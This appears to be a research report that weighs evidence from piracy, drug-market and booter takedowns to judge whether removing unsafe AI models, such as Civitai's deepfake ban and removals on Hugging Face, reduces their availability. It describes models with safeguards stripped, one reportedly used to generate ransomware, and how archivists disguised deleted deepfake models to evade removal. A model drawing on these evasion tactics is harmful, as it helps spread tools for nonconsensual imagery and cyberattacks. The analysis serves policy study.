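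After Megaupload was shut down in January 2012, digital film sales rose more in countries where the site had been more popular. Danaher and Smith estimate that the shutdown raised the studios' digital film revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks, with no clear sign of the increase fading. They repeated the comparison a year later and found no similar jump after January, so the time of year probably doesn't explain the increase. But most of the variation in Megaupload's popularity came from four countries (France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico), and the estimate would be wrong if something else raised sales there in early 2012.

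Only a small minority of Megaupload's users seem to have started paying. The estimates imply 53,500 to 66,400 extra purchases and rentals a week, or about a million over the 18 weeks. The two sites had about 24 million visitors in these countries in December 2011, so there was one extra transaction for every 20 to 25 visitors. The number of new customers may have been higher, because the study covered only three studios and left out DVDs, cinema tickets and television.

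The study did not measure piracy, so it can't show how many of the other visitors found their films elsewhere. It also can't separate the effect of losing Megaupload from the effect of how its competitors reacted. Aguiar and colleagues report that within days, two rival cyberlockers stopped letting people download files that someone else had uploaded, and many others followed. Prosecuting Megaupload frightened other hosts into changing their rules, which the arrests at kino.to apparently did not do.

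Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, offer an explanation for why closing kino.to and closing Megaupload had different results. After kino.to closed, the videos were still on the cyberlockers, so a successor only had to rebuild a list of links. Megaupload's closure cut off access to the files themselves and broke the links to them on other sites, so a successor had to find and upload a huge collection again.

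Like Megaupload, Hugging Face stores the files themselves, but its collection of unsafe models is far smaller. If each of the 8,608 safety-removed repositories that Sokhansanj found took up 15.8 gigabytes, the most common size, they would fill about 136 terabytes, roughly half a per cent of what Megaupload held. A few determined hobbyists could store that much, so losing a model host would be easier to recover from than losing Megaupload.

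### Blocking one site and blocking many

British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in several waves, which let Danaher and colleagues compare blocking one site with blocking many in the same country. In 2012, the providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in the UK. They blocked 19 video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The sites stayed online, and people could still reach them through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, or through copies at new addresses.

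The researchers examined whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their habits more than people who had rarely or never used them. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016) had used a similar method in *Website Blocking Revisited* to study the 2014 wave, with monthly data on more than 50,000 British internet users.

Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase legal viewing. Its users went to other piracy sites and VPN services. The two broader waves of blocking reduced total piracy and raised the use of paid legal streaming sites by 7% to 12% among the people they affected. The 2014 wave also led to new paid subscriptions.

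Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the trouble of finding another site, learning to use it and deciding whether it is safe. This trouble grows faster than the number of blocked sites. To see why, suppose there are 20 equally well-known piracy sites and each person knows a random few of them. The table gives the chance that a block covers every site a person knows.

| Sites blocked, out of 20 | Person who knows one site | Person who knows three sites |
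|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 11% |
| 15 | 75% | 40% |
| 19 | 95% | 85% |

The first few blocks hardly affect someone who knows three sites, but going from 10 blocked sites to 15 almost quadruples the chance that this person has to search for a new one. Some real sites are better known than others, so blocking the most popular one would affect more than 5% of people who know only one site, but everyone else would still have a site to use.

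Other things changed between the waves besides the number of sites blocked. The earlier blocks were still in force in 2014, so that year's result reflects the combined effect of several court orders. Legal streaming was also expanding in Europe, so people who lost a piracy site in 2014 had a better alternative than they would have had in 2012. The Pirate Bay was also a different sort of site, because it indexed files for BitTorrent, a system in which users download from each other. The study is good evidence that broad blocking can work, but it can't establish how much of the improvement came from blocking more sites.

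### Three drug markets at once

Online drug markets resemble ordinary shopping sites, with listings, seller profiles and customer reviews. They run on Tor, a network that hides the location of users and servers, and take payment in cryptocurrency. US authorities closed the first of them, Silk Road, in October 2013. Within six weeks the number of dealers had doubled on one rival market and more than quadrupled on another.

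In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries carried out a broader action, Operation Onymous. They arrested 17 people and closed several markets, including Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) examined those three markets and two large ones that stayed open, Agora and Evolution, from 41 weeks before the operation to 21 weeks after it. They estimated sales from the number of customer reviews, since most buyers leave one.

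Sales had been rising before the operation, then fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had not touched. They recovered in the first week of January 2015 and later climbed far above their previous level. The number of active dealers took longer to recover, but by March it had nearly returned to its October peak. Dealers' prices barely changed. This fits poorly with the theory that enforcement works like a tax on sellers, although dealers could have secretly raised prices by sending smaller or weaker doses.

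Of the dealers who had sold only on the three closed markets, the researchers found 6% on Agora or Evolution four weeks later and 8% after twelve weeks. By contrast, 89% of dealers who had already sold on both a closed market and a surviving one were still active after twelve weeks. The low figures may mean that many dealers quit, but they could also have changed names, moved to smaller markets or gone back to selling in person. The researchers matched dealers by username, so they could not distinguish a dealer who chose an unrelated name from one who had quit.

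A quarter of the dealers who had sold only on the surviving markets also disappeared within four weeks. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni treat this as part of the operation's effect, but dealer accounts on these markets are often short-lived, and the study does not show how many would have disappeared in an ordinary month.

The data are also incomplete, because the automated program an independent researcher used to collect the pages sometimes missed a week and never captured every listing. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni therefore relied on long-term trends and did not run the usual statistical tests. The nine-week slump is probably real, since it appears in several measures, but its exact length is uncertain.

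*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers more markets, 39 in all, between October 2013 and November 2015. It estimates that the number of sellers dropped by 627 after Operation Onymous, an international police operation, and by 910 after Evolution closed in March 2015. Evolution's administrators had shut the site and kept the money that customers had deposited. Their fraud removed more sellers than the police operation did, perhaps because Evolution had grown so large.

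### The market that police ran

In Operation Bayonet in 2017, police tried to exploit the way users move between markets. The FBI took AlphaBay, the largest market, offline in early July without revealing that it was responsible. Many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, a smaller market that the Dutch police had already secretly taken over. The Dutch police ran Hansa for 27 days, switching off the encryption of private messages and collecting information such as buyers' street addresses. On 20 July they closed the site and announced what they had done.

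van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for displaced sellers on Dream Market, which became the largest market after the operation. Before July, about 20 people a day joined its forum. Afterwards more than 60 did, and on some days 180. The researchers identified 220 sellers who registered in July and August and searched for their earlier accounts. They used usernames and PGP keys, the cryptographic codes with which sellers prove their identity to customers.

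About half of the new sellers had previously sold on AlphaBay, 2% on Hansa and 8% on both. The remaining 40% had no history that the researchers could trace. Two thirds of the sellers with a known history had kept both their username and their key, so their old customers could recognize them.

Sellers from AlphaBay began arriving immediately, as sellers had after earlier closures. After the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, few of its sellers arrived under identities that anyone could link to them, while the number of sellers without a history grew. Van Wegberg and Verburgh conclude that many sellers had taken fright and started again under new names. A seller who does this loses every review and regular customer.

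That explanation is plausible but not certain. Some of the sellers without a history may really have been new. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so it would have supplied fewer migrants even if nobody had been afraid. On the same day, the FBI revealed its role in closing AlphaBay, so the fear can't all have come from the takeover of Hansa. But at least some sellers were trying to hide their past. The researchers found a handful who had changed both name and key but given themselves away, for instance by reusing an email address.

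The study followed sellers for less than two months and did not measure total drug sales. It also covered only 220 sellers, a tiny number compared with AlphaBay's 40,000 seller accounts. The study is better evidence that the operation damaged reputations than that it reduced the drug supply.

Later closures did not always cause the same disruption. In April 2022 German police seized the servers of Hydra, a market for Russian speakers, and several successors then competed for its sellers and customers. In June 2025 a European operation closed Archetyp, which had over half a million users and more than 17,000 listings. Its sellers resurfaced elsewhere within hours, according to *An archetypal drug market* by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. They brought signed proof of their identity, so they kept their reputations, whereas many sellers seem to have abandoned theirs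 after Hansa closed.

### Attack-for-hire services

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with internet traffic until it goes offline. Customers typically pay $10 to $20 a month and need little technical skill. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how police action between 2014 and 2019 affected the number of attacks. They used five years of attacks recorded by a network of decoy computers, and 18 months of running totals published by the booters. Both sources showed attacks falling at the same times and for similar periods, which makes the results more credible, since neither source is complete.

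After a single booter (a service that sells denial-of-service attacks) was closed, attacks fell significantly but briefly. Highly publicized court cases had no consistent effect. According to a research summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, the effect of arrests lasted about two weeks. Two broader actions had longer effects.

In October 2016, just after its owner spoke to an FBI agent, the large forum HackForums banned advertisements for booters and closed the section where they appeared. Attacks fell for 13 weeks, although no booter had lost its website. A replacement forum appeared a few months later, but it attracted fewer than 800 members before closing in 2018. This suggests that customers had trouble finding booters without a familiar place to look. Police had also arrested the alleged operators of two well-known booters in the two months before the ban, which may explain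 part of the fall in attacks.

In December 2018 the FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 web addresses, which took seven booters offline just before Christmas, usually a busy time for attacks. Collier and colleagues found that attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks and that the structure of the market changed permanently. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which analysed five months of internet traffic, found only a temporary reduction after the same operation, which is compatible with a fall lasting ten weeks. One booter soon returned at a new address.

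Police repeated the exercise on a larger scale in December 2022 and May 2023. Researchers who tracked both waves found that more than half of the booters from the first wave came back at new addresses, typically within a day. The new sites looked much like the old ones but drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The first wave reduced attacks by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks, and the second had little effect. The market as a whole recovered even though the returning booters had lost most of their visitors, presumably because customers found other services.

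### Why some effects lasted longer

The table compares the closures by what users could still turn to afterwards.

| What closed | What remained | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| kino.to, 2011 | The videos, and 19 other sites with links | Former users' piracy visits down 27%, total visits nearly normal by the end of the year |
| Megaupload, 2012 | Rival cyberlockers, many with new limits on sharing | Studios' digital revenue up 6.5–8.5% for at least 18 weeks |
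| British access to The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Nearly all other piracy sites | No increase in legal viewing |
| British access to 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014 | Less familiar sites, and VPNs | Less piracy, and paid legal viewing up 7–12% |
| Three large drug markets, 2014 | Two other large markets | Sales down for about nine weeks, then higher than before |
| HackForums' booter section, 2016 | The booters, and less popular forums | Fewer attacks for 13 weeks |
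| Seven booters, 2018 | Other booters | Attacks down by a third for at least ten weeks |

These effects are in different units, so their sizes can't be ranked. A 7% rise in legal viewing might accompany a much larger or smaller fall in piracy.

Broad action generally worked better than narrow action in the same market. Operation Onymous is a partial exception. Police closed three of the five large markets that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied, but sales recovered within about two months. Agora, which stayed open, had the most listings of any market before the operation, so buyers who lost Silk Road 2 could find much the same drugs there. Whether a good substitute remains seems to matter more than how many sites police close.

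Repeated action had mixed results. The later British blocks worked, but the second wave against booters in 2023 achieved little. This may be because the British blocks stayed in force, while a booter could return at a new address within days. If so, a host that deletes an unsafe model once would probably achieve less than one that keeps checking for new copies. But this comparison rests on only two series of actions, which differed in many other ways.

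Trust affected sellers most when they had something to lose. The takeover of Hansa was alarming because the police could have collected names, addresses and evidence of sales. Someone who downloads a free model gives the host much less information, and running a model is usually legal. Users of a secretly compromised model host would probably worry instead that the files might contain malicious code, a fear that no closure in these studies tested.

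Some closures fragmented supply and others concentrated it. German piracy spread over more sites, but after Operation Onymous the drug market Evolution's share grew to about 72% of all reviews on the markets studied. Researchers who tracked users after drug markets closed found that about two thirds of those who moved chose the same new market, usually the largest. Buyers want a market with many sellers and reviews, and sellers want one with many buyers. Someone watching a film needs only a working link, so a small site will do. Downloading a model is more like watching a film, except that the reputation of the account sharing it also matters. A closure could therefore scatter the files over many accounts while most users move to one trusted successor.

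### Casual and determined users

Most of the lasting reductions probably came from people who were not very committed. Research on users who moved between drug markets found that closures mainly drove away people who traded little, while the most active users quickly found a new market. The British users who turned to VPNs after the first block were also willing to take some trouble, and often to pay, to keep access.

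The number of users and the amount of use can therefore fall by different amounts. Suppose 90 people each download one model a month and ten people each download 30. If a closure drives away two thirds of the first group and none of the second, the number of users falls by 60%, but downloads fall by only about 15%, from 390 to 330. Researchers could judge the same closure a success or a failure depending on which figure they used.

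Neither figure measures harm directly. If most of the harm came from people who act on impulse, such as a teenager who wants a fake sexual picture of a classmate, a little extra trouble could prevent much of it even if total downloads hardly changed. A criminal building a paid hacking service has more reason to keep looking and needs only one copy. The piracy and drug studies can't show how users of unsafe models divide between these groups, because they measured different people with different reasons to persist.

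## What happened when unsafe models and their distributors were removed

Nobody has studied the removal of an unsafe model as closely as researchers studied the closure of kino.to. The evidence comes from one large ban, two smaller removals and a leading account that stopped publishing without any enforcement. Journalists and researchers have counted some of the models that reappeared, but they haven't counted how many people gave up looking for them.

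There is even less information about earlier removals. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018, people kept trading sexual deepfakes on a specialized site, MrDeepFakes, which closed on 4 May 2025. In early 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA language model only to approved researchers. Someone leaked the weights about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but they kept circulating. In July, Meta let the public download the next version, so the leaked one mattered less.

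### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai had long prohibited sexual pictures of real people. But Hawkins and colleagues found that a model that could make them could stay on the site if the sample images on its page were not explicit. In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai stopped people from earning money on content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

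In May, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws in the United States and Europe among its reasons. 404 Media predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily".

Payment companies had power over Civitai, which needed them to process customers' payments, but little over the people who made the models. By the end of 2024, the makers of the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" had received about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents a model. Civitai also let users offer payment for custom work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025, of which only 323 asked for deepfakes. Most makers therefore had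 little income to lose, which may be why so many people were willing to save the models without being paid.

Estimates of how many models the ban removed differ, mainly because the number was growing. Hawkins and colleagues' count of 34,439 ends in December 2024. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined 221,304 add-ons on Civitai in January 2025 and classed about 15%, or about 33,000, as deepfake models. 404 Media later used Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and put the number at 50,000 or more. Users were uploading almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models a month in late 2024. At that rate the total would have reached about 45,000 by May, so 50,000 is plausible and is the better figure to compare with what reappeared.

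Civitai's users had time to prepare. They began organizing an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, after Civitai indicated that pressure from payment companies was forcing it to change its content rules. When Civitai announced the ban, it gave uploaders "a short period of time" before deleting their models. The Discord group grew to hundreds of members, some of whom shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. By mid-July, about two months after the ban, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there, mostly under uninformative names.

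That is about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted. The true share was higher if the reporter looked up only some of the 50,000, and the group was still adding models. The other 45,000 or so are still the best evidence that the ban may have suppressed part of the supply, but nobody has published a check of how many of them survive anywhere.

Hugging Face hosted far fewer deepfake models before the ban. Hawkins and colleagues found just under 200 in December 2024, although they searched only two model families and left out rarely downloaded models. The archive project probably accounts for most of the increase, but not all of it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes one model, intended for making sexual images of a teenage-looking actress, that had been on the site for almost five months by July 2025, so someone uploaded it well before the ban.

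A few accounts had uploaded much of the archive. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had examined, and the company removed some of them. Hugging Face did not close the most prolific uploaders' accounts, which still held many similar models. Closing those accounts would have tested whether the archive could survive a second removal without the advance notice that Civitai had given before the first.

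### How far use fell

The number of models that reappeared is a poor measure of how much people used them. The "Celebrity" models on Civitai had 14.9 million downloads over 26 months, an average of about 570,000 a month. The deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Hugging Face had about 78,000 a month. Other sites would have needed more than half a million extra downloads a month to keep the total steady after the ban.

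One model in ten survived, but people presumably saved the popular models first. The 100 most popular models were 0.3% of the total but had almost 10% of the downloads, so if the 5,000 surviving models were mostly popular ones, they could have satisfied far more than a tenth of the demand. Someone who wanted pictures of a little-known person may still have found nothing.

Download counts for the copies would help settle this, but Hugging Face publishes them only by repository, and archivists often put hundreds of models in one. The counts would also leave out people still using models from before the ban.

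Ghosh and colleagues report that both sexual and non-sexual deepfakes still appeared to be on Civitai in early 2026, when they were writing. Enforcement had been patchy before the ban too. Civitai was supposed to put a notice on requests involving real people, stating that only non-sexual images were allowed. The notice was on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake requests but only 58% of the sexual ones, which the rules already prohibited. The researchers couldn't tell whether requests fell after the ban because their data end in January 2025, four months before it, and they call for a study to find out.

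### What researchers found a year later

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) reports a search of eight sites for image models that uploaders advertised for uses that hosts prohibit or restrict. The search found 23,947 models, of which 935 were for depicting real people. Most of the others made sexual pictures or copyrighted characters. The 935 are not evidence of a collapse from the earlier 34,439, because the search used general terms, about ten for each kind of prohibited content, and could easily have missed a model whose page gave only an actress's name.

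One of the eight sites is an archive that lists models from other hosts and links to copies of the files. Of the 8,318 models the researchers found there, 997 had been deleted from Civitai but were still available. These are 12% of the models in the archive and 4% of all the models in the study, although the paper's abstract gives 12% as the share of all the models. The researchers did not count deleted models that were no longer available, so neither percentage is the share of deleted models that remained available.

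Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden migration to the archive, but a single bulk import by the archive's operators seems more likely than thousands of people moving their own models. Of the archive's models dated April 2025, 79% were dated 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Dates from individual moves should have been more spread out. The operators may have planned the import before the rules changed.

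Uploads to Civitai of the kinds of model in the study hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May. This is weak evidence that the rules had no effect, because most of these models did not depict real people and the ban on those that did came during May. The data also run to May 2026, so both figures probably leave out models that Civitai had deleted before the researchers searched.

Some copying happens without any takedown. Wang and colleagues found 9,760 entries that hosts had copied from other hosts to enlarge their collections. On one site, 93% of the models in the study came from Civitai. These copies would survive a deletion on Civitai even if no user had organized an archive. Some developers dislike this copying. Four of them filled the descriptions of 12 models with Chinese political terms, partly because a strictly moderated site might then delete unauthorized copies.

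The archive draws on many sites, but a quarter of its entries in the study link to files on Hugging Face. 424 accounts uploaded those 3,820 files, and a third of the repositories hold more than 100 model files each. Two repositories contain the same 9,982 files, so deleting one would leave every file available in the other. If Hugging Face deleted both, along with the other copies it hosts, a quarter of the archive's entries would lose at least one source.

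By comparison, 2,804 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" models to Civitai. The two studies cover different kinds of model, so comparing their numbers doesn't measure a change in one market. The numbers suggest, however, that the ban may have left fewer people supplying deepfake models, because volunteers who copy in bulk replaced people who had each uploaded a few models of their own.

Cui and colleagues found even greater concentration where people look for models. They collected posts between 27 January and 8 March 2026 from a 4chan board where people request and share fake sexual images. Users had shared working links to 1,451 sexual image models, 864 of them designed to depict a particular person. One archive supplied 98.7% of these models. Of the models shared through it, 63% had been deleted at least once from the site where they first appeared.

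Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should focus on preventing harmful models from being published, because deleting them does so little. Their data can't establish this because the researchers counted only links that still worked, which leaves out any deleted models that disappeared. The 63% comes to about 900 deleted models. That would mean 90% survived if hosts had deleted 1,000 such models in all, but only 10% if they had deleted 9,000. The study does show that eight months after Civitai's ban, people who visited the right forum could easily find hundreds of deleted models.

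### Fakes that don't need a deepfake model

People can also replace a deleted model with a different technique. Training a model of a particular person typically requires at least 20 photographs, which is one reason so many of these models depict celebrities. Newer tools can undress or animate someone from a single photograph, and some websites charge as little as six cents an image.

Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on 4chan. They found that 56% depicted people who were not celebrities, which they compare with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of the difference comes from where the researchers looked, since MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities and the 4chan board takes requests for anyone. But the software also differed. SDXL, the base for many celebrity add-ons, was used to make 36% of the wholly synthetic images of celebrities and 18% of those of other people.

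Civitai's ban therefore targeted a method that matters most for fakes of celebrities. Even if it had worked perfectly, many teenagers could have remained as exposed as before to fakes made by classmates. A rise in the total number of fakes after May 2025 would not mean that the ban had failed, because tools that need only one photograph were spreading at the same time.

### The disappearance of Triangle104

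Triangle104 was the second-largest repackager in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, with 936 compressed copies of safety-removed models. 10a Labs identified many of these by words such as "uncensored" in their names and descriptions. They made up 74% of Triangle104's output, so the account must also have published about 330 other models. The account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face sometime after 10a Labs finished collecting data in early March 2026. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner closed the account.

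10a Labs cites the case as evidence that removals don't meaningfully reduce availability, and states that the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". The paper has no measurement to support this, because all its Hugging Face data date from before the account disappeared and it reports no later search for the 936 models.

The claim also doesn't distinguish Triangle104's copies of other people's models from other copies of those models. Triangle104's copies survive only if somebody saved or re-uploaded them, and 10a Labs gives no figures for that. The producers' originals probably do survive, along with any compressed versions that other repackagers had made. Losing a compressed version could matter to a user with an ordinary computer, at least until somebody makes another.

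Without Triangle104's files, 7,228 of the 8,164 copies would remain, an average of 2.1 per original instead of 2.4, so most users would probably have had alternatives. But the account may have made the only compressed version of some models. 10a Labs could check this with its list of copies.

The removal did not directly fragment supply. If nobody replaced the 936 copies, the largest repackager's share rose from 36% to 40%, and the HHI for copies rose from 1,430–1,500 to about 1,660–1,740. Removing a large distributor can concentrate a market when an even larger one remains.

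### One version of GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026, according to Blanco. In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered version whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. When Stokel-Walker checked in November, the account that had published it still offered another altered GLM-5.3, with almost the same name but without the reference to cyberattacks. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The account's owner claimed that this model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

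The account was also advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 and had updated one of its models in the previous few days. Other producers' models marketed for cyberattacks were also still online, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

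The removal probably had a negligible effect on availability, because anyone who wanted the removed version could get a close substitute from the same supplier. It was a failed takedown only if Hugging Face was trying to make such models hard to get. Hugging Face may just have been acting on a complaint about one page, or objecting to how the owner advertised the model. Nobody has reported how many people had downloaded the removed version, or whether downloads of the substitute rose afterwards.

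The removal might have affected how producers describe their models more than which models they publish. If they conclude that Hugging Face objects to the word "offensive", they can leave it out and upload the same weights. One case is not enough to tell whether this is happening, and some producers were evidently not worried, since they were still advertising their models for attacks a month later.

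### TheBloke, a leading account that simply stopped

In 2023 the best-known repackager was an account called TheBloke, which converted models of all kinds, including some with their safeguards removed. That September the blogger maddes8cht (2023) described it in *theBloke's Impact* as the unofficial go-to source for compressed models and praised its speed, reliability and documentation.

TheBloke stopped publishing new models in early 2024 and is not among the five largest repackagers in 10a Labs' data, which begin in January of that year. Its page was still on Hugging Face in June 2026, so it probably did not stop because of enforcement. TheBloke was probably also the less active account that stayed in Sokhansanj's top twenty because of its lifetime downloads.

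At least two accounts seem to have taken over parts of its role. One, a general repackager, grew from 2,472 followers on Hugging Face in October 2024 to 8,204 by September 2025, when its page showed two new conversions published within about an hour of each other. It also selects models for LM Studio, a desktop program for running them, which gives it an audience that a newcomer would lack. The other account, the largest in 10a Labs' data, is now the leading repackager of safety-removed models.

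No source shows that TheBloke's users moved to these two accounts. Followers might have tripled because more people were running models at home. The largest repackager of safety-removed models appears in 10a Labs' data from the first month, so it may have been established before TheBloke stopped. The length of any gap is also unknown. Users may hardly have noticed the change if TheBloke's successors were already active, but it could also have taken months for anyone to match TheBloke's speed and documentation.

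Replacing TheBloke was easier than replacing an account that a host had closed. All of TheBloke's existing models stayed online, so successors only had to convert new ones, and they had no reason to fear that their own accounts would be closed. By contrast, when the US authorities prosecuted Megaupload, rival sites restricted file sharing within days. TheBloke's case is good evidence that no single repackager is indispensable, but it doesn't show how many people would take over if hosts regularly closed the leading accounts.

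### What a comparison group would add

Supply continued in some form in each of these cases. It is hard to estimate how much a removal reduced it without a comparison group, especially for Civitai's ban, because MrDeepFakes closed in the same month, new laws were arriving, and the software was improving. A before-and-after count would combine the ban's effect with the effects of those other changes.

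Better comparisons are possible, though nobody seems to have published one.

| Case | Evidence of replacement so far | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai's ban | Over 5,000 models on Hugging Face within about two months | New fakes of people whose models survived, and of people whose models disappeared |
| Triangle104 | None published | Use of models that only this account had compressed, and of models that others had compressed too |
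| GLM-5.3 version | Close substitutes never left the site | Downloads of the account's other version before and after the removal |
| TheBloke | Two other accounts now lead | Time from a model's release to its first compressed copy, before and after the account stopped |

Invented figures for Civitai illustrate how much a comparison group could change the estimated effect of the ban. Suppose the monthly number of new fakes of people whose models disappeared fell by 30%, from 1,000 before the ban to 700 afterwards, while the number for people whose models survived rose from 1,000 to 1,200 because the software had improved. Without the ban, the number for the first group would probably have risen to 1,200 too, so losing the models reduced fakes of them by about 42%.

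Even this comparison could mislead, because volunteers probably saved models of the most popular celebrities, and fakes of those people might have increased faster anyway. Some users who couldn't find a model of one actress may also have switched to another whose model survived. The ban would then have increased fakes of the second actress, and the comparison would exaggerate how many fakes the ban prevented overall.

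These studies have no comparison group, so their evidence is strongest on whether removed models can be replaced and how soon replacement can begin. A single surviving copy shows that a deleted model is still available to someone. Civitai's users started replacing its models before it deleted them, and Hugging Face left substitutes for the removed GLM-5.3 version online throughout. Claims that a removal made no difference need much more evidence, because the people it stopped leave little trace. For example, someone who searched Civitai for a model of a classmate, found nothing and gave up would not appear in any of these studies.

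## Whether scattered distributors are harder to watch

Takedowns could move the distribution of unsafe models out of sight without ending it, because people who find a model on an unmonitored site leave little trace, as do people who give up looking. Researchers, hosts and police have to find a model, recognize what it does, link it to an account and learn how people use it. When distributors move to smaller sites, some of these steps become much harder and others change little.

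### Finding a model

Large public hosts are easy to search. Sokhansanj found thousands of safety-removed models by searching for keywords, and the count that Stokel-Walker reported came from tags alone. The online catalogue that updates hourly lists each safety-removed model's files and when it appeared. It also tracks disappearances, so outsiders can notice a removal quickly, but they can't tell from it who removed the model or where its files went.

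These methods fail on sites that outsiders can't search. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that its data leave out two Chinese hosting sites, private repositories, direct downloads and models that people run on their own servers. Nobody knows how much distribution happens through these channels.

Models can also be hard to find on Hugging Face itself. In July 2025, 404 Media found that the volunteers who copied Civitai's deleted models there gave them names such as "LORA" (a common type of add-on) or "Test model". Searching for an actress's name would not have found them. Hawkins and colleagues counted deepfake models using the models' public descriptions. Repeating that count after the ban would have missed many of these copies and overestimated how far supply had fallen.

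Users still had to find the disguised models, so the volunteers built a separate website where anyone could enter a deleted model's name and get links to the copies. 404 Media's reporter found the copies through the same website. The volunteers could have restricted it to members, but then fewer people could have used it. A distributor who wants a large audience will find it hard to hide from researchers.

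### Recognizing a copy

The website also accepted file fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, and changing a single byte produces a different one. Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models included the fingerprints that Civitai had used, so the reporter could identify a file called "Test model" without running it to see whom it depicted.

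Fingerprints also work across hosts. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) used one in late November 2026 to show that Ollama still offered an exact copy of a malicious model that Hugging Face had disabled. The check required only the file's listing, not the file itself.

But fingerprints identify only exact copies, and *EvoCache* found that different publishers' compressed versions of a model almost never have a file in common. A search for one publisher's fingerprints would usually miss the others' versions. Fingerprints probably work better for deepfake models, which are small enough to share uncompressed.

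Somebody also has to record the fingerprint while the file is accessible. This was possible for tens of thousands of deepfake models during the years Civitai hosted them publicly. If a producer shares a new model only in a private group, its fingerprint won't be on any list. Scattering therefore makes new models harder to recognize than old ones.

Without a match, researchers have to examine or run the model. They can usually download it from a public host, sometimes after accepting the owner's conditions, but the operators of a members-only site can refuse them access.

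### Linking models to an account

A public host lists an account's models together, and some owners disclose more about themselves. Transformer found that one of the most prolific uploaders of Civitai's deleted models mentioned its ties to the archive project in its Hugging Face profile. 10a Labs connected two leading repackagers through what one of them had written about itself.

A distributor who moves can choose a new name, but followers may not recognize it. Many of the drug sellers whom van Wegberg and Verburgh traced after AlphaBay closed kept their old identities, so some people will accept being recognizable to keep their reputation.

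If people pass model files directly to each other, as they do with BitTorrent, there may be no single account to find. Researchers might learn who first listed a model but not who supplies it now.

### An archive that preceded any takedown

One members-only archive already distributes models by BitTorrent. Park (2026), writing on a Korean forum for AI developers, examined its public catalogue on 30 November 2026. The catalogue listed 33 items, 23 of them safety-removed models, and the full list totalled about 936 gigabytes.

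People join the archive by invitation or by applying to its operators. Members earn credit for keeping files available to others. The highest rate, four times the usual, is for a model with only one remaining copy.

Park compared the catalogue with Hugging Face and found that every item's fingerprints matched the original's. All 30 source repositories were still online and open for anyone to download on 1 December. The archive was therefore preparing for removals that had not happened. Civitai's users, by contrast, had waited for signs that the site would change its rules before acting.

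If Hugging Face deleted those repositories, researchers would still know which models the archive had listed, but not whether anyone could get them. Only members can see how many copies of each model exist, and the operators say they don't store the network addresses of people sharing files. Park did not see the members' pages and could not confirm that anyone was sharing the files.

Closing the archive might not disperse its collection for long. The catalogue contains enough technical information for another site to reconnect people who still hold the files.

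However, the archive's safety-removed models take up only about 391 gigabytes, less than 0.04% of the more than 1,000 terabytes that the hourly catalogue tracks. Its application process also deters casual users, so this kind of archive may preserve a model but make it available to very few people. The archive would matter more if members re-uploaded its files to public sites after a takedown.

### Learning how people use the models

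Download counts are less informative than they seem. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company counts every request for certain files, including requests only for information about a file. Someone who copies a whole repository of compressed versions of a model adds one download for each file in it.

Hugging Face can see much more than it publishes. Its *Publisher Analytics* describes request logs that some paying organizations can buy for their own models. The logs give the time, country and region of each request, and a scrambled code for the user or internet address. Hugging Face could presumably produce similar records for an unsafe model. If that model moved to a private archive, researchers would lose a rough download count, and Hugging Face could no longer tell whether 1,000 downloads came from 1,000 people or from one person's automated software.

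Even detailed logs don't show what happens after a download. 10a Labs argues that applications reveal more about use than models do, because developers describe what their applications are for. Its collection of GitHub applications includes 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. It also includes 110 applications, some of which may overlap with these, that mention Telegram, a messaging service where people can use a model without installing it.

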